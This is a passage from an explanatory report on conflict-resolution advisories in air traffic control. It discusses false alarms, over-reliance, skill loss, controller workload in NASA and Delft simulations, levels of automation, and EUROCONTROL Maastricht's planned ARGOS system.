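Speed is a poor measure of a resolution's quality. In screen recordings, controllers who found conflicts themselves sometimes delayed a clearance to fit it into a larger plan. When the software found the conflict, they tended to "see and fix" it, and rarely waited until the last 200 seconds before the predicted loss of separation. The blank display may have encouraged this. If a controller resolved a conflict by turning an aircraft, the traffic disappeared from the display, and she had to switch the display back on to see when the aircraft could return to its route. Some controllers found this cumbersome,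 which may have made level changes more attractive.

The study is therefore weak evidence that controllers resolve conflicts more slowly when a machine detects them, and somewhat better evidence that they plan differently. A real advisory tool would leave the traffic visible, so the controller could keep scanning. But it would also propose the solution, removing another reason to examine the traffic.

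### When false alarms teach controllers to ignore a tool

Under-reliance often begins with false alarms. Conflicts are rare compared with pairs of aircraft that pass safely, so even good detection software can produce more false alarms than correct warnings. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 pairs, of which 10 are in conflict. It detects all 10 but also flags 2% of the other 990, or about 20 pairs, so about two thirds of its warnings are false. Designers could raise the threshold for a warning, but the tool would miss some real conflicts, which they usually consider worse.

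After many false alarms, a controller may respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a task similar to flying while a cockpit display warned them about other aircraft. As false alarms became more common, the students complied with fewer warnings and did better on the flying task. Ignoring a poor alarm system can therefore be a sensible use of attention, but it is dangerous when a warning is real.

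False alarms are common in real air traffic control too. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008) that 62% of conflict alerts in American en-route centres were a nuisance. They based this on how long the alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded, so they could have counted a real warning as a nuisance if a controller wrongly ignored it.

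*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined short-term conflict alerts in West African upper airspace. Experts judged 313 of 315 alerts over eleven months to be false. With only two real alerts in that time, controllers could hardly learn from experience that the alerts deserved attention.

False alerts don't always make controllers ignore true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied radar data surrounding 497 alerts at five American facilities. For each alert, they checked whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long this took and whether the aircraft lost separation. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, or more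 losses of separation.

The false alerts did little harm, probably because controllers were looking for conflicts themselves and used the alert as a backup. They had often acted before it went off. The lack of harm is good evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect in that setting, though five facilities are too few to rule out a smaller one. The finding may not hold for controllers who depend on software to find conflicts and propose solutions, because they would have less independent knowledge to fall back on.

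Controllers can also ignore advisories for reasons other than false alarms. In MUFASA, they rejected some advisories that were their own solutions. A controller who often rejects sound advisories may stop reading them altogether, unless she has learned when the tool performs poorly and doubts it only then.

Better warnings may also help. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), one tower controller was working both the local and helicopter positions. The NTSB recommended making conflict alerts more noticeable and meaningful according to the severity of the conflict. If minor and urgent alerts look the same, controllers have to investigate each one to find out which are urgent. The recommendation doesn't show that this controller had learned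 to ignore alerts because of false alarms.

### A safer tool with a weaker check

Improving a tool reduces false alarms and faulty advisories, but it may also reduce checking. The number of unsafe advisories a controller accepts depends on both how many she gets and how many she catches. Suppose she gets 200 advisories a shift, 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, and she catches 80% of the unsafe ones. On average, she gets one unsafe advisory every five shifts and accepts one every 25 shifts.

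The developers then make the tool ten times safer, so that only 1 in 10,000 advisories is unsafe. If the controller checks less because the tool is so good, she might catch only half of the unsafe ones.

| | Original tool | Safer tool, same checking | Safer tool, weaker checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advisories per shift | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Share caught | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Unsafe acceptances per shift | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
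| One unsafe acceptance every | 25 shifts | 250 shifts | 100 shifts |

The controller now accepts 0.01 unsafe advisories a shift, a quarter as many as with the original tool. Developers who assumed that she would still catch 80% would predict 0.004, a tenfold improvement. The smaller improvement is still worthwhile, because even if she stopped checking completely, she would accept 0.02 a shift, half as many as with the original tool.

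There is evidence for the direction of this effect, but not for its size. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when a system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they worked manually. In the example, a controller who works 200 shifts a year would see 40 unsafe advisories from the original tool but only four from the safer one, so she would also get much less practice at recognising them.

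Accepting an unsafe advisory doesn't always lead to a loss of separation. The controller may notice the problem while monitoring the turn, or the short-term alert may warn her. However, these protections are not fully independent of her first check, because if she has stopped scanning the traffic, she may miss the faulty advisory and also be slow to notice the aircraft getting closer.

### Losing the skill to work without the tool

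A controller who seldom resolves conflicts herself can get worse at it, even if she stays attentive. She might forget which solutions work well for a particular crossing, or take longer to judge how large a turn should be. This also makes it harder for her to check advisories, because she uses the same knowledge to recognise a bad solution.

The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, warns in its *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025) that controllers could become less proficient at resolving conflicts by hand and making decisions under pressure, the skills they would need if an AI system failed. The paper argues against licensing controllers purely on the systems they use, and emphasising human skill supports that argument, but it gives no measurements of how quickly controllers lose their skills. In a 2023 review, Trapsilawati, Li and Yisi also connect skill loss with controllers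 losing their mental picture of the traffic, and note that little research has examined the human side of conflict resolution.

The lack of direct evidence of skill loss is unsurprising, since few controllers have used advisories long enough to lose a skill. A good study would follow controllers for months or years and regularly test them without the tool. A three-day simulation can show that a controller is slow to take over when the tool fails, but not whether her underlying ability has declined.

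Skill also matters more when there is more traffic to handle. In August 2023, a fault in the British flight plan system forced staff to process plans manually. The failure did not involve lost skill, but staff could handle far fewer flights manually, and about 2,000 were cancelled. If advisories let a sector accept more aircraft than a controller could manage alone, and the advisories then stopped, cancelling later departures would not help with the aircraft already in the sector.

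### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to show how confident the software is in each advisory, much as the report on the Bulgarian trial recommended for conflict predictions. Strickland and colleagues found that people are less influenced by a less reliable aid, which supports this, but they compared whole aids, not confidence ratings that change from one advisory to the next. Helldin's experiments with drivers and air defence operators, described above, are closer to what a controller would need.

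Confidence ratings take time to read and can be wrong for the same reason the advisory is wrong. If nobody has entered a climb clearance into the software, it may give a high rating to a turn that puts two aircraft in danger. Controllers may also stop checking highly rated advisories. As with explanations, controllers need to see the facts behind a rating, such as the age of the weather forecast.

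Controllers can practise with faulty advisories in a simulator to experience errors they would seldom see in real traffic and learn that the tool may fail without warning. This may help, because research found that people caught more failures when systems were less reliable. But they still did worse than without automation, so practice may not fully restore how well controllers check advisories.

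Training exercises with deliberate faults take controllers away from their normal work, and instructors have to choose the faults carefully. If every exercise contains an obvious error, controllers will learn to look for obvious errors in exercises. Some exercises should contain no fault, and some should contain a conflict that the software misses, because catching a bad advisory and noticing a missing one require different habits. Instructors shouldn't put deliberate faults into live advisories, since a controller might accept one.

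The controller could also form a plan before she sees the software's solution. She could then compare the two, and the advisory couldn't replace her own thinking. The NASA study supports this only indirectly, because it varied who detected the conflict rather than who planned first.

This remedy gives up much of the time that advisories are meant to save. A controller who spent an extra 30 seconds planning for each of 200 advisories would spend 100 more minutes per shift. The remedy might also increase under-reliance, since controllers in MUFASA were less willing to accept a colleague's solution than their own. It would be more practical to use it for a sample of conflicts, and with one advisory in ten, the extra time would be 10 minutes a shift. The controller should be able to see the solution at once whenever a conflict is urgent.

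Controllers can maintain their skill at resolving conflicts most directly by regularly working without advisories. IFATCA recommends manual exercises and simulator training. The argument for such work rests mainly on general knowledge about practice and on comparison with pilots. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a 2026 paper that uses aviation as a model for surgeons, reports that the FAA tells pilots to maintain their manual flying skills and to keep checking that automated results are reasonable.

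Britain requires controllers to control traffic for at least 14 hours a month. If they had advisories throughout those hours, they would still need some time to find and solve conflicts themselves. Doing this only in quiet traffic would be safer but would not prepare them for a failure at a busy time, while switching the tool off in heavy traffic would remove help when they need it most. A reasonable compromise is to work manually in light or moderate live traffic and use a simulator to practise for the busiest situations, including failures that begin while several aircraft are already in conflict.

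## Do advisories reduce the controller's workload?

The remedies for over-reliance take up time that advisories are meant to save. In simulations, advisories have clearly reduced workload in traffic far heavier than today's. The evidence that they help in ordinary traffic is much weaker, partly because few experiments have included everything a controller does.

### Measuring mental effort

Nobody can observe workload directly, so researchers usually ask controllers about it. During a simulation, the controller may respond to a prompt every few minutes by rating her workload, for instance from 1 to 7. These ratings show how workload changes, but answering adds a small task, and a very busy controller may answer late. After the run, she can fill in a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.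 Her answers can show that a tool eases one burden and adds another. However, she answers from memory, and a few bad minutes may skew her answers.

Researchers can also add a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If the controller responds more slowly, the traffic is probably taking up more of her attention. This measure doesn't depend on her opinion, but the extra task adds to her workload. Researchers can avoid the extra task by timing her responses to advisories or pilots' calls, though a quick answer to an advisory may only mean that she didn't check it.

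Sensors can record brain activity, heart rhythm or muscle tension without interrupting the controller. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* that these signals cannot separate the sources of workload. If a tool lowers mental demand but raises frustration, the sensors might show no change.

The number of aircraft is much easier to measure, and American centres use it to limit the traffic in each sector. But ten aircraft cruising on parallel routes need far less attention than ten climbing and descending through one another's levels. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of aircraft, because any two can conflict. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190.

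### Solving time against checking time

An advisory can save the controller from having to find a solution herself, but she has to check it, and if she rejects it, she has to solve the conflict anyway. If solving a conflict takes s seconds, checking an advisory takes c seconds, and she rejects a share r of the advisories, her average time per conflict with the tool is c + r × s. The tool therefore saves time only if r is less than 1 − c/s.

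The table uses invented times. Solving a conflict by hand takes 60 seconds, and checking an advisory takes either 25 or 45.

| Advisories rejected | Average time with a 25-second check | Average time with a 45-second check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 25% | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 43% | 51 seconds | 71 seconds |
| 58% | 60 seconds | 80 seconds |

The tool saves time if the controller rejects less than 58% of its advice with the shorter check, or less than 25% with the longer, 45-second check. Controllers in MUFASA rejected 25% of their own solutions and 43% of their colleagues'. With the 45-second check, the tool would save no time at the 25% rejection rate and would add 11 seconds per conflict at the 43% rate.

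In practice, the controller may change an advisory slightly instead of rejecting it, and checking a bad one may help her find a better solution. But an advisory may also interrupt her while she is working on something else. The average also doesn't show how long the worst cases take. If she spends 25 seconds checking an advisory and then rejects it, the conflict takes 85 seconds instead of 60, and an airliner at 480 knots flies another 3.3 miles in the extra 25 seconds.

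The tool saves the most time if she doesn't check at all, so lower workload can be a sign of weaker checking.

### Advisories at three times the traffic

*Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) describes a study at NASA's Ames Research Center in California that compared three ways of resolving conflicts. In the manual mode, participants worked out solutions with a trial-planning tool. In the interactive mode, they could also ask for an advisory from a version of Erzberger's algorithm, then accept, change or reject it. In the automatic mode, the software resolved conflicts alone.

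Only four of the nine participants were controllers, all retired with more than 20 years' experience. Four others were pilots with recent aviation degrees, and one was a student preparing to apply for controller training. They worked 30-minute runs with about 30, 60 or 90 aircraft, representing current, double and triple traffic. Homola assumed that conflicts increase with the square of traffic, so the runs contained roughly 8, 32 and 61 to 73 conflicts. Each participant did two runs at each traffic level in both the manual and interactive modes.

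Participants rated their workload from 1 to 7 every five minutes, and rated its peak again after each run.

| Average result per run | Current traffic | Double traffic | Triple traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, manual | 1.1 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Workload, with advisories | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Peak workload rated afterwards, manual | 1.3 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| Peak workload rated afterwards, with advisories | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
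| Losses of separation, manual | 0.06 | 1.8 | 28.2 |
| Losses of separation, with advisories | 0.06 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Losses of separation, automatic | 0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

At triple traffic, advisories greatly reduced workload and losses of separation. The manual average of 5.1 probably understates the difference, because it leaves out a retired controller who gave up during both manual runs at that level. At double traffic, advisories significantly reduced losses of separation and the peak workload that participants reported afterwards, but not the workload ratings they gave during the run.

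At current traffic levels, the advisories had almost no workload to reduce, but they might still be useful in a control room today. The participants' only task was to resolve conflicts, which the software detected for them with perfect accuracy. They sent clearances by data link and did not have to talk to pilots or hand aircraft over to other sectors. In another NASA simulation that included many of a controller's usual tasks, participants rated their workload at nearly 4 out of 7 with similar traffic.

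The results at triple traffic also raise doubts about how carefully participants checked the advisories. They asked for an average of 105 in 30 minutes, or one every 17 seconds. If each had taken 25 seconds to check, as in the invented example, checking alone would have taken 44 minutes. Participants changed only 3% of these advisories, compared with 9% at current traffic, even though they rated them less acceptable (5.7 out of 7, compared with 6.6). Homola suggests that they may have accepted the advice out of necessity. If so, some of the reduction in workload came from accepting solutions that participants would have changed given more time.

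The automatic mode is harder to compare with the other two. Homola ran it only once for each traffic scenario. The software also started resolving conflicts eight minutes before a predicted loss of separation, while participants could start twelve minutes before. The simulation left out the short-term backup in Erzberger's concept, which might have prevented some of the losses of separation.

### Three hours with storms and arrival times

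In NASA's 2010 simulations, controllers had more of their normal tasks but did little of the checking, because the software detected conflicts and usually sent resolutions straight to the aircraft. The simulations therefore show how workload changes when software takes over routine conflicts, not when a controller must approve every resolution.

*A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) reports 30-minute runs at about 1.5 times and twice current traffic. The software and controllers together resolved more than 99% of conflicts. Workload rose with traffic but usually remained manageable, and controllers found the arrangement less acceptable at the higher traffic level.

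*Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, Homola and colleagues, 2011) describes longer runs from the same research campaign. On four afternoons, twelve controllers worked eight high-altitude sectors for three hours, in one-hour shifts with half-hour breaks between them. Six were current FAA managers qualified to control traffic, and six had recently retired. Each run contained 2,216 or 3,060 aircraft. One sector, normally limited to 18 aircraft, at times had more than 60.

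Controllers supervised the software and handled the conflicts it could not resolve within set limits. They also steered aircraft around storms and made sure arriving aircraft reached certain points on time. The researchers varied the number of arrivals and whether storms were growing, shrinking or absent.

The number of aircraft didn't explain the workload. In the first hour of the two runs with heavy arrival traffic, the sectors contained an average of 19.6 and 20.1 aircraft, but controllers reported much higher workload in the second of these runs, which began with storms. Across all runs, they rated mental workload at 4.8 out of 7 with storms and 3.7 without. Heavy arrival traffic had a similar effect, with an average rating of 4.6 compared with 3.4 for light arrival traffic. Workload stayed high for a while after the storms had gone.

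*Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance*, by Prevot, Mercer and colleagues, gives a further account of these runs. Without intervention, the traffic would have produced 1,450 losses of separation. The controllers and software prevented about 97% of these, but the remaining 42 were still far too many for twelve hours of traffic. Late or missed conflict detection contributed to 64% of the 42, and controllers' errors of judgement contributed to 12%. In another 12%, controllers and software issued resolutions that interfered with each other.

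Twenty of the 42 losses occurred in the third hour, compared with ten in the first and twelve in the second. Fatigue may have contributed, but traffic was also lighter in the first hour. About 31% of losses occurred in the first ten or last three minutes of a controller's shift. Those minutes make up 22% of a one-hour shift, and with only 42 losses, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Controllers also rated the system's acceptability from 1 to 10. The average fell from 7.2 in the first hour to 6.6 in the third. About a quarter of the third-hour ratings were in the "uncontrollable" range, which the average alone doesn't show. A half-hour experiment would not have detected this decline.

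Controllers still had to steer aircraft around storms, and they did this less well when they were busy. In growing storms, aircraft spent 29% as many minutes in storm cells as they would have without intervention when arrival traffic was light, and 49% as many when it was heavy. This was partly because the forecasts assumed that the storms would not grow. But the result also shows that a controller's other work is still limited when conflict resolution is automated.

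### Advisories only when the controller needs them

A tool could save checking time by offering advisories only when the controller is struggling. Designers often plan to trigger such help when sensors or performance measures show that workload has risen. IJtsma and colleagues instead tried to prevent the rise. They cite research in which half of controllers' resolutions after a short-term alert created another conflict and a further alert, so a busy controller can add to her own workload.

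Their software checked each instruction a participant gave and counted the pairs of aircraft that would lose separation within five minutes. It compared this count with those for four alternatives, in which one of the two conflicting aircraft turned left or right. If the participant's instruction added more conflicts than the best alternative, the software recorded it as a decision that made the traffic harder to manage. After one, two or three such decisions, depending on the run, it offered advisories for 30 seconds. Participants had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory before the software carried it out.

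The experiment at Delft University of Technology involved eighteen students and staff with some experience of simulated air traffic control, but no professional controllers. The researchers left out two whose performance was much worse than the others'. Participants handled about eleven aircraft at a time, all at one level, and could resolve conflicts only by turning aircraft. The runs lasted 15 minutes at twice normal speed and included nine planned conflicts. Participants also did a run without advisories.

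When a single bad decision was enough to trigger help, advisories were available 24% of the time. Participants created significantly fewer extra conflicts than without help, and the software issued fewer short-term alerts. Participants also gave fewer heading instructions, but they had to click to accept or reject advisories, so their total number of actions stayed about the same or rose slightly.

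Workload did not fall significantly, either in the ratings participants gave every minute or in the NASA questionnaire afterwards. Mental demand was slightly lower when help appeared more often, but effort and frustration were higher. Participants nevertheless said the system had helped reduce their workload. They may have valued the help at difficult moments, even if it made little difference over the whole run.

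Much of the frustration came from advisories that interfered with participants' plans. A participant might knowingly put two aircraft on conflicting courses to solve a more urgent problem, intending to turn one again later. The software treated the first turn as final, so it counted the planned conflict as a mistake. IJtsma and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for professional controllers, who probably plan further ahead. They suggest showing controllers how the situation between pairs of aircraft will develop and leaving the decisions to them, or letting controllers choose when they want more help.

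The experiment is good evidence that timely advice can prevent some conflicts that people create themselves, but weak evidence about the workload of professional controllers. It had only sixteen participants and their ratings varied widely, so it could have missed a modest reduction in workload.

### Quiet hours and sudden peaks

Low workload can be a risk too, because a bored controller may become complacent or lose track of the traffic. After quiet periods in the three-hour simulation, controllers called the work "dull and boring" and said they "never had to step in". After the busiest periods, they called the workload "pretty intense", although the tools had not changed.

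After the third hour, the researchers asked controllers 33 times whether they wanted more tasks for themselves. Controllers suggested tasks 17 times, most often approving climbs and descents. The researchers also asked 13 times what else the software should do, and each time controllers named tasks they wanted to hand over. A fixed division of work therefore left some controllers with too little to do and others with too much.

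An average workload rating can hide swings in workload. A controller who rates her workload at 1 for 50 minutes and 6 for 10 minutes has an average of 1.8. A colleague who rates hers at 3 for the whole hour has a higher average, but her hour is probably safer.

Automation can make peaks in workload worse by resolving the easy conflicts and leaving the controller with the hard ones. In NASA's 2010 simulations, the software had to involve the controller before turning an aircraft by more than 31 degrees or changing its level by more than 2,200 feet. These limits let the controller judge drastic manoeuvres, but the conflicts that required them were likely to be the hardest.

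Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sector has 16 easy conflicts an hour, which take a minute each, and four hard ones, which take two minutes each. By hand, the controller spends 24 minutes on conflicts. If software handles the easy ones, she spends eight. But if she has stopped following the traffic closely, she may need an extra minute to understand each hard conflict, which brings the total to 12 minutes. The software still halves her work over the hour. If a storm causes all four hard conflicts within four minutes, however, she has 12 minutes of work to do in that time. Without the software, she would have about nine minutes of work, including one easy conflict.

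In the three-hour simulation, the short-term backup caused one such problem. Two minutes before a predicted loss of separation, it sent one or both aircraft a new heading. This usually resolved the immediate conflict but left each redirected aircraft without a route to its destination, so the controller had to create and send one. Conflicts with other aircraft during these detours contributed to 24% of the losses of separation. Controllers found it particularly annoying and time-consuming to return aircraft to their routes, and they named this task in 12 of the 13 requests for more automation. NASA then began developing a function to find a conflict-free route back.

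An earlier simulation also suggests that conflicts arising at short notice are harder to resolve. Homola and colleagues report that in 2008 the medium-term software resolved 98% of conflicts at two and three times current traffic, but only 75% of short-notice conflicts were resolved successfully.

### More safety or more traffic

A controller with time to spare can look further ahead, leave larger margins or offer pilots better routes. In Homola's manual runs at current traffic levels, some participants shortened aircraft's routes even though their only task was to resolve conflicts. Managers can also use the spare time to send more aircraft through the sector. Prevot and colleagues give this increase in traffic as the main purpose of automating separation, because the controller's workload limits how many aircraft a sector can accept.

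Homola's figures show why it is dangerous to judge extra traffic by workload alone. Participants with advisories rated their workload at 2.9 at triple traffic, only slightly higher than the 2.6 they reported without advisories at double traffic, but they had 4.1 losses of separation per run instead of 1.8. Roughly 6% of the planned number of conflicts ended in a loss of separation in both cases, but there were twice as many conflicts at triple traffic.

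In the earlier checking example, extra traffic can quickly use up the time that advisories save. Suppose a sector has eight conflicts in half an hour, solving a conflict takes 60 seconds, checking an advisory takes 25, and the controller rejects 20% of advisories and solves those conflicts herself. She then needs an average of 37 seconds per conflict. If conflicts increase with the square of traffic, 27% more aircraft produce about 13 conflicts. Handling them takes about eight minutes, as long as solving the original eight without advisories.

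| | Conflicts in half an hour | Time spent on them | Time needed if the tool stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 8 | 8 minutes | No change |
| Tool, same traffic | 8 | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Tool, 27% more traffic | 13 | 8 minutes | 13 minutes |

With the extra traffic, the controller is as busy with conflicts as she was before the tool arrived, and her other tasks have grown too. If the tool stops working, she has 62% more conflict work than in the original sector and less recent practice at doing it by hand. Managers could avoid this by keeping traffic at a level she can handle alone, but would give up most of the extra capacity. If they raise the limit, they have to leave each controller enough spare time to cope without the tool until traffic can be reduced.

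## How should decisions be divided between controller and machine?

Requiring a controller to approve every resolution limits how much the software can help her, because checking each one properly takes time. Designers can let the software do more without her approval, but she then has less chance to stop a mistake.

Designers have four main options. With advice on request, the software works out a resolution only when the controller asks for one. Under management by consent, it proposes resolutions unprompted but acts only after she approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless she intervenes, or calls her in only for cases it cannot handle. The fourth option is to divide the flights, so that the machine makes all the decisions for some aircraft and the controller makes them for the rest.

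### Two scales of automation

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four jobs that a machine can do: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A tool can do these jobs to different degrees. Medium-term conflict detection, for instance, does much of the analysis but leaves the choice of action to the controller. The paper uses a scale of ten levels of automation for choosing and carrying out actions.

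| Level | What the computer does | Corresponding option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Resolving conflicts by hand |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | Advice on request |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few | Advice on request |
| 4 | Suggests one | Advice on request |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Management by consent |
| 6 | Gives the human limited time for a veto, then acts | Management by exception |
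| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Management by exception, or whole flights |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Whole flights |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Whole flights |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | None of the four |

If the controller does nothing, the two aircraft continue towards each other at level 5, but one of them turns at level 6.

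The level of a tool with an "accept" button depends on what the button does. If clicking it sends the clearance by data link, the tool is at level 5. If the controller still has to give the clearance by radio, the tool has only suggested it and is at level 4. A sector has no single level when the machine handles some flights entirely, since those flights may be at level 8 while the controller handles the others at level 1.

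EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses fewer levels in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. At level 1, the machine assists with information (1A) or with decisions (1B). At level 2, it also acts. In 2A (cooperation), it works towards the human's goal and the human keeps full authority. In 2B (collaboration), the two share a goal and can redistribute tasks as they go, and the human has only partial authority. At level 3, the machine decides and acts alone. A human steps in if the machine raises an alert (3A), or not at all (3B).

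On EASA's scale, advice on request is level 1B. Management by consent is also 1B if the controller transmits the clearance herself, and probably 2A if the system sends it when she clicks. Management by exception with a veto is closest to 2B. Giving the machine whole flights is 2B if the controller watches them and can take them back, and 3A if she deals with them only when the machine alerts her. These placements are approximate because EASA's levels depend largely on who has authority, while the ten-level scale describes who does what and in what order.

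### What the controller must know, and how long she has

Suppose airliners A and B are again on crossing tracks, a little over five minutes from their closest point of approach, and the software's solution is to turn B 10 degrees left. The turn keeps them at least 5 miles apart if B starts it within about three minutes.

If the software gives advice only on request, the controller already knows about the conflict when she asks and has probably looked at both aircraft. She can ask at any point that leaves time to check the answer and instruct the pilot. If the software fails, she loses a few seconds but still has the conflict in mind. But she gets no help with a conflict that neither she nor the detection software has noticed.

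Under management by consent, the controller has to know the surrounding traffic well enough to make the checks described earlier. She has about three minutes, minus the time needed to send the clearance and the time the crew takes to react. If she doesn't answer, nobody resolves the conflict. She also has to notice for herself if the software stops working, because the screen shows no advisories when the sector is quiet either.

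Management by exception requires the same knowledge, but the software sets the deadline. In the Delft experiment with advisories for overloaded participants, the participants had 15 seconds to object before the software carried out an advisory, which is less than the 25 seconds assumed for a check in the workload examples. The designers could allow more time, but that would delay the turn. A controller who doesn't object may agree with the advisory or may be busy talking to another pilot, and the software can't distinguish between the two. If an advisory is faulty and she misses the deadline, the aircraft starts an unsafe manoeuvre and she has to reverse it.

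The safer default depends on how often the controller is too busy to answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software produces 200 advisories a shift, of which the controller cannot answer 20 in time, and that 1 in 1,000 advisories is unsafe. Under management by exception, the software carries out those 20 unchecked, which leads to an average of 0.02 unsafe actions per shift. Under management by consent, the software does nothing in those 20 cases. If 1 in 100 of the unresolved conflicts ends in a loss of separation, the average is 0.2 losses per shift, ten times the number of unsafe actions under management by exception.

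This favours management by exception only if she keeps checking the other 180 advisories. If she gets used to letting the time run out, all 200 go through unchecked, which again gives 0.2 unsafe actions per shift.

When the machine controls whole flights, the controller doesn't judge each clearance it issues. She needs to know which aircraft it controls and roughly what they will do, because she has to keep her own aircraft clear of them. The important time limit is how long the traffic remains safe after the machine stops controlling its flights. If it fails completely, she must take over several aircraft at once that she has not been following closely.

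### ARGOS in Maastricht

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre plans to use three of these options in turn. It wants ARGOS to propose the best conflict-free solutions, and to carry them out by itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic. *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, a presentation by Hendrickx, the centre's head of air traffic management development, lists the aims as reducing controllers' routine work and stress, handling more traffic, and allowing more time for simulator training.

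Hendrickx compares two routes to full automation, using self-driving cars as a model. In the first, the centre would gradually automate more functions for all traffic. He argues that this inevitably leads to a stage in which the machine makes most decisions and people monitor it. In the second, which Maastricht chose, the centre fully automates a small, simple part of the traffic early on and then expands it. Controllers keep the complex traffic, with software to help them decide.

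This reasoning fits the evidence on complacency. But Hendrickx defines the middle stage of the first route as one in which developers neglect operators' needs, which makes that route look worse than it has to be. A centre could automate gradually and still design the work around its controllers. Controllers would also have to monitor the machine on the second route if they remain responsible for the flights it controls.

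*Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control environment*, a Delft thesis by Verkade, describes the three stages. In the first, ARGOS proposes resolutions and efficient trajectories. In the second, it also sends clearances by data link once the controller approves them. In the third, it handles basic traffic without supervision but can still call for a human. According to Verkade, the controller is responsible for the traffic in the first two stages and ARGOS is responsible in the third. This division establishes who controls the aircraft, but not who would be liable for an accident.

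On the ten-level scale, these stages are roughly levels 3 to 4, level 5, and levels 7 to 9. Diedrich (2026) explains that Maastricht numbers them 3, 5 and 8 on a separate European scale. *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung*, Diedrich's student project at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, compares ways of returning an aircraft from machine to controller. Diedrich describes the third stage as one for sectors with little traffic where all aircraft have working data link.

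"Basic" can therefore mean two things. The centre could automate a whole sector at quiet times, or automate simple flights that share a sector with complex ones. Automating a quiet sector is easier because the machine controls all the aircraft in it. Automating the simple flights in a mixed sector gives controllers more relief in the busy hours, when they need it most, but requires a way to divide the flights between controller and machine.

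ARGOS has to keep larger margins the further ahead it predicts. Hendrickx lists a required distance of 5 miles now, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. If the requirement rises evenly between those points, A and B would need about 7.1 miles, because after the turn they would be just under five minutes from their closest point of approach. The 10-degree turn, which leaves 8 miles, would pass, and the 8-degree turn, which leaves 7 miles, would narrowly fail. ARGOS is also supposed to keep aircraft inside the sector, put them in order at the exit and produce stable solutions. Stable solutions would address the complaint from earlier European trials that proposals changed too quickly to check.

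Without a controller to listen to a readback, the machine needs another way to confirm that the crew has understood. ARGOS would compare each new level it has sent with the level selected on the aircraft's autopilot, and each new route with the route in the flight computer. These checks, like the warnings controllers already get, would not catch a clearance that was wrong from the start.

According to Diedrich, EUROCONTROL designs the solutions so that traffic stays safe for a certain period if an aircraft loses its data link or fails to follow a clearance within two minutes. The controller can use that period to take over. In the example, B could start its 10-degree turn two minutes late and still pass 6 miles from A, but a three-minute delay would reduce the distance to 5 miles. If ARGOS waited two minutes before alerting the controller, she would have one minute to understand the conflict,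 reach the crew and get the aircraft turning. After that, she would need a larger turn or a different solution.

ARGOS appears to have still been in development in 2026. EUROCONTROL's undated description calls it a future system, and Diedrich wrote in January that the centre was working on it. Trials or a limited introduction could have followed by October, but neither source shows that ARGOS was operational.

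### Which flights should the machine get?

If the machine handles only some flights in a busy sector, the choice of flights matters. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025) studied this choice with professional controllers from Maastricht.

In Verkade's first simulator experiment, the controllers chose which flights to delegate and mostly ignored the allocation the software suggested. Most also rejected giving the machine one geographical sector and the controller another, preferring to divide flights by how much each interacted with other traffic. Verkade adds that the software based its suggestions on simple features, such as how much an aircraft had to climb or descend, while the controllers looked at the traffic around each aircraft and along its route.

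De Rooij then tested whether controllers agree on what makes a flight complex. He added a single flight to snapshots of real traffic and asked controllers to rate its complexity. They differed on individual flights but reliably identified the simplest and most complex ones. This suggests that a centre could use one allocation scheme for everyone, which would be much easier than the personalised advice tried in MAHALO. But an allocation scheme is most likely to be wrong about flights of middling complexity, and agreement about the extremes does not help with those.

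His last and most realistic experiment used the sectors over Brussels to compare sorting flights by traffic flow with sorting them by their interactions with other flights. Controllers preferred sorting by interactions, which also slightly improved efficiency. This supports using interactions as the criterion, though small gains in a simulator may not justify a more complicated system in service.

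Verkade turned this criterion into software that keeps updating the allocation. For every incoming flight, the software uses a filter to count the aircraft that the flight is likely to interact with. Kumbhar and colleagues had developed the filter earlier, and it checks whether two aircraft will overlap in altitude, path and time. In a test with professional controllers, it identified the relevant aircraft with a success rate of about 90%. Verkade's default settings included a threshold of five interactions and a minimum share of 25% of the flights each for the controller and the machine.

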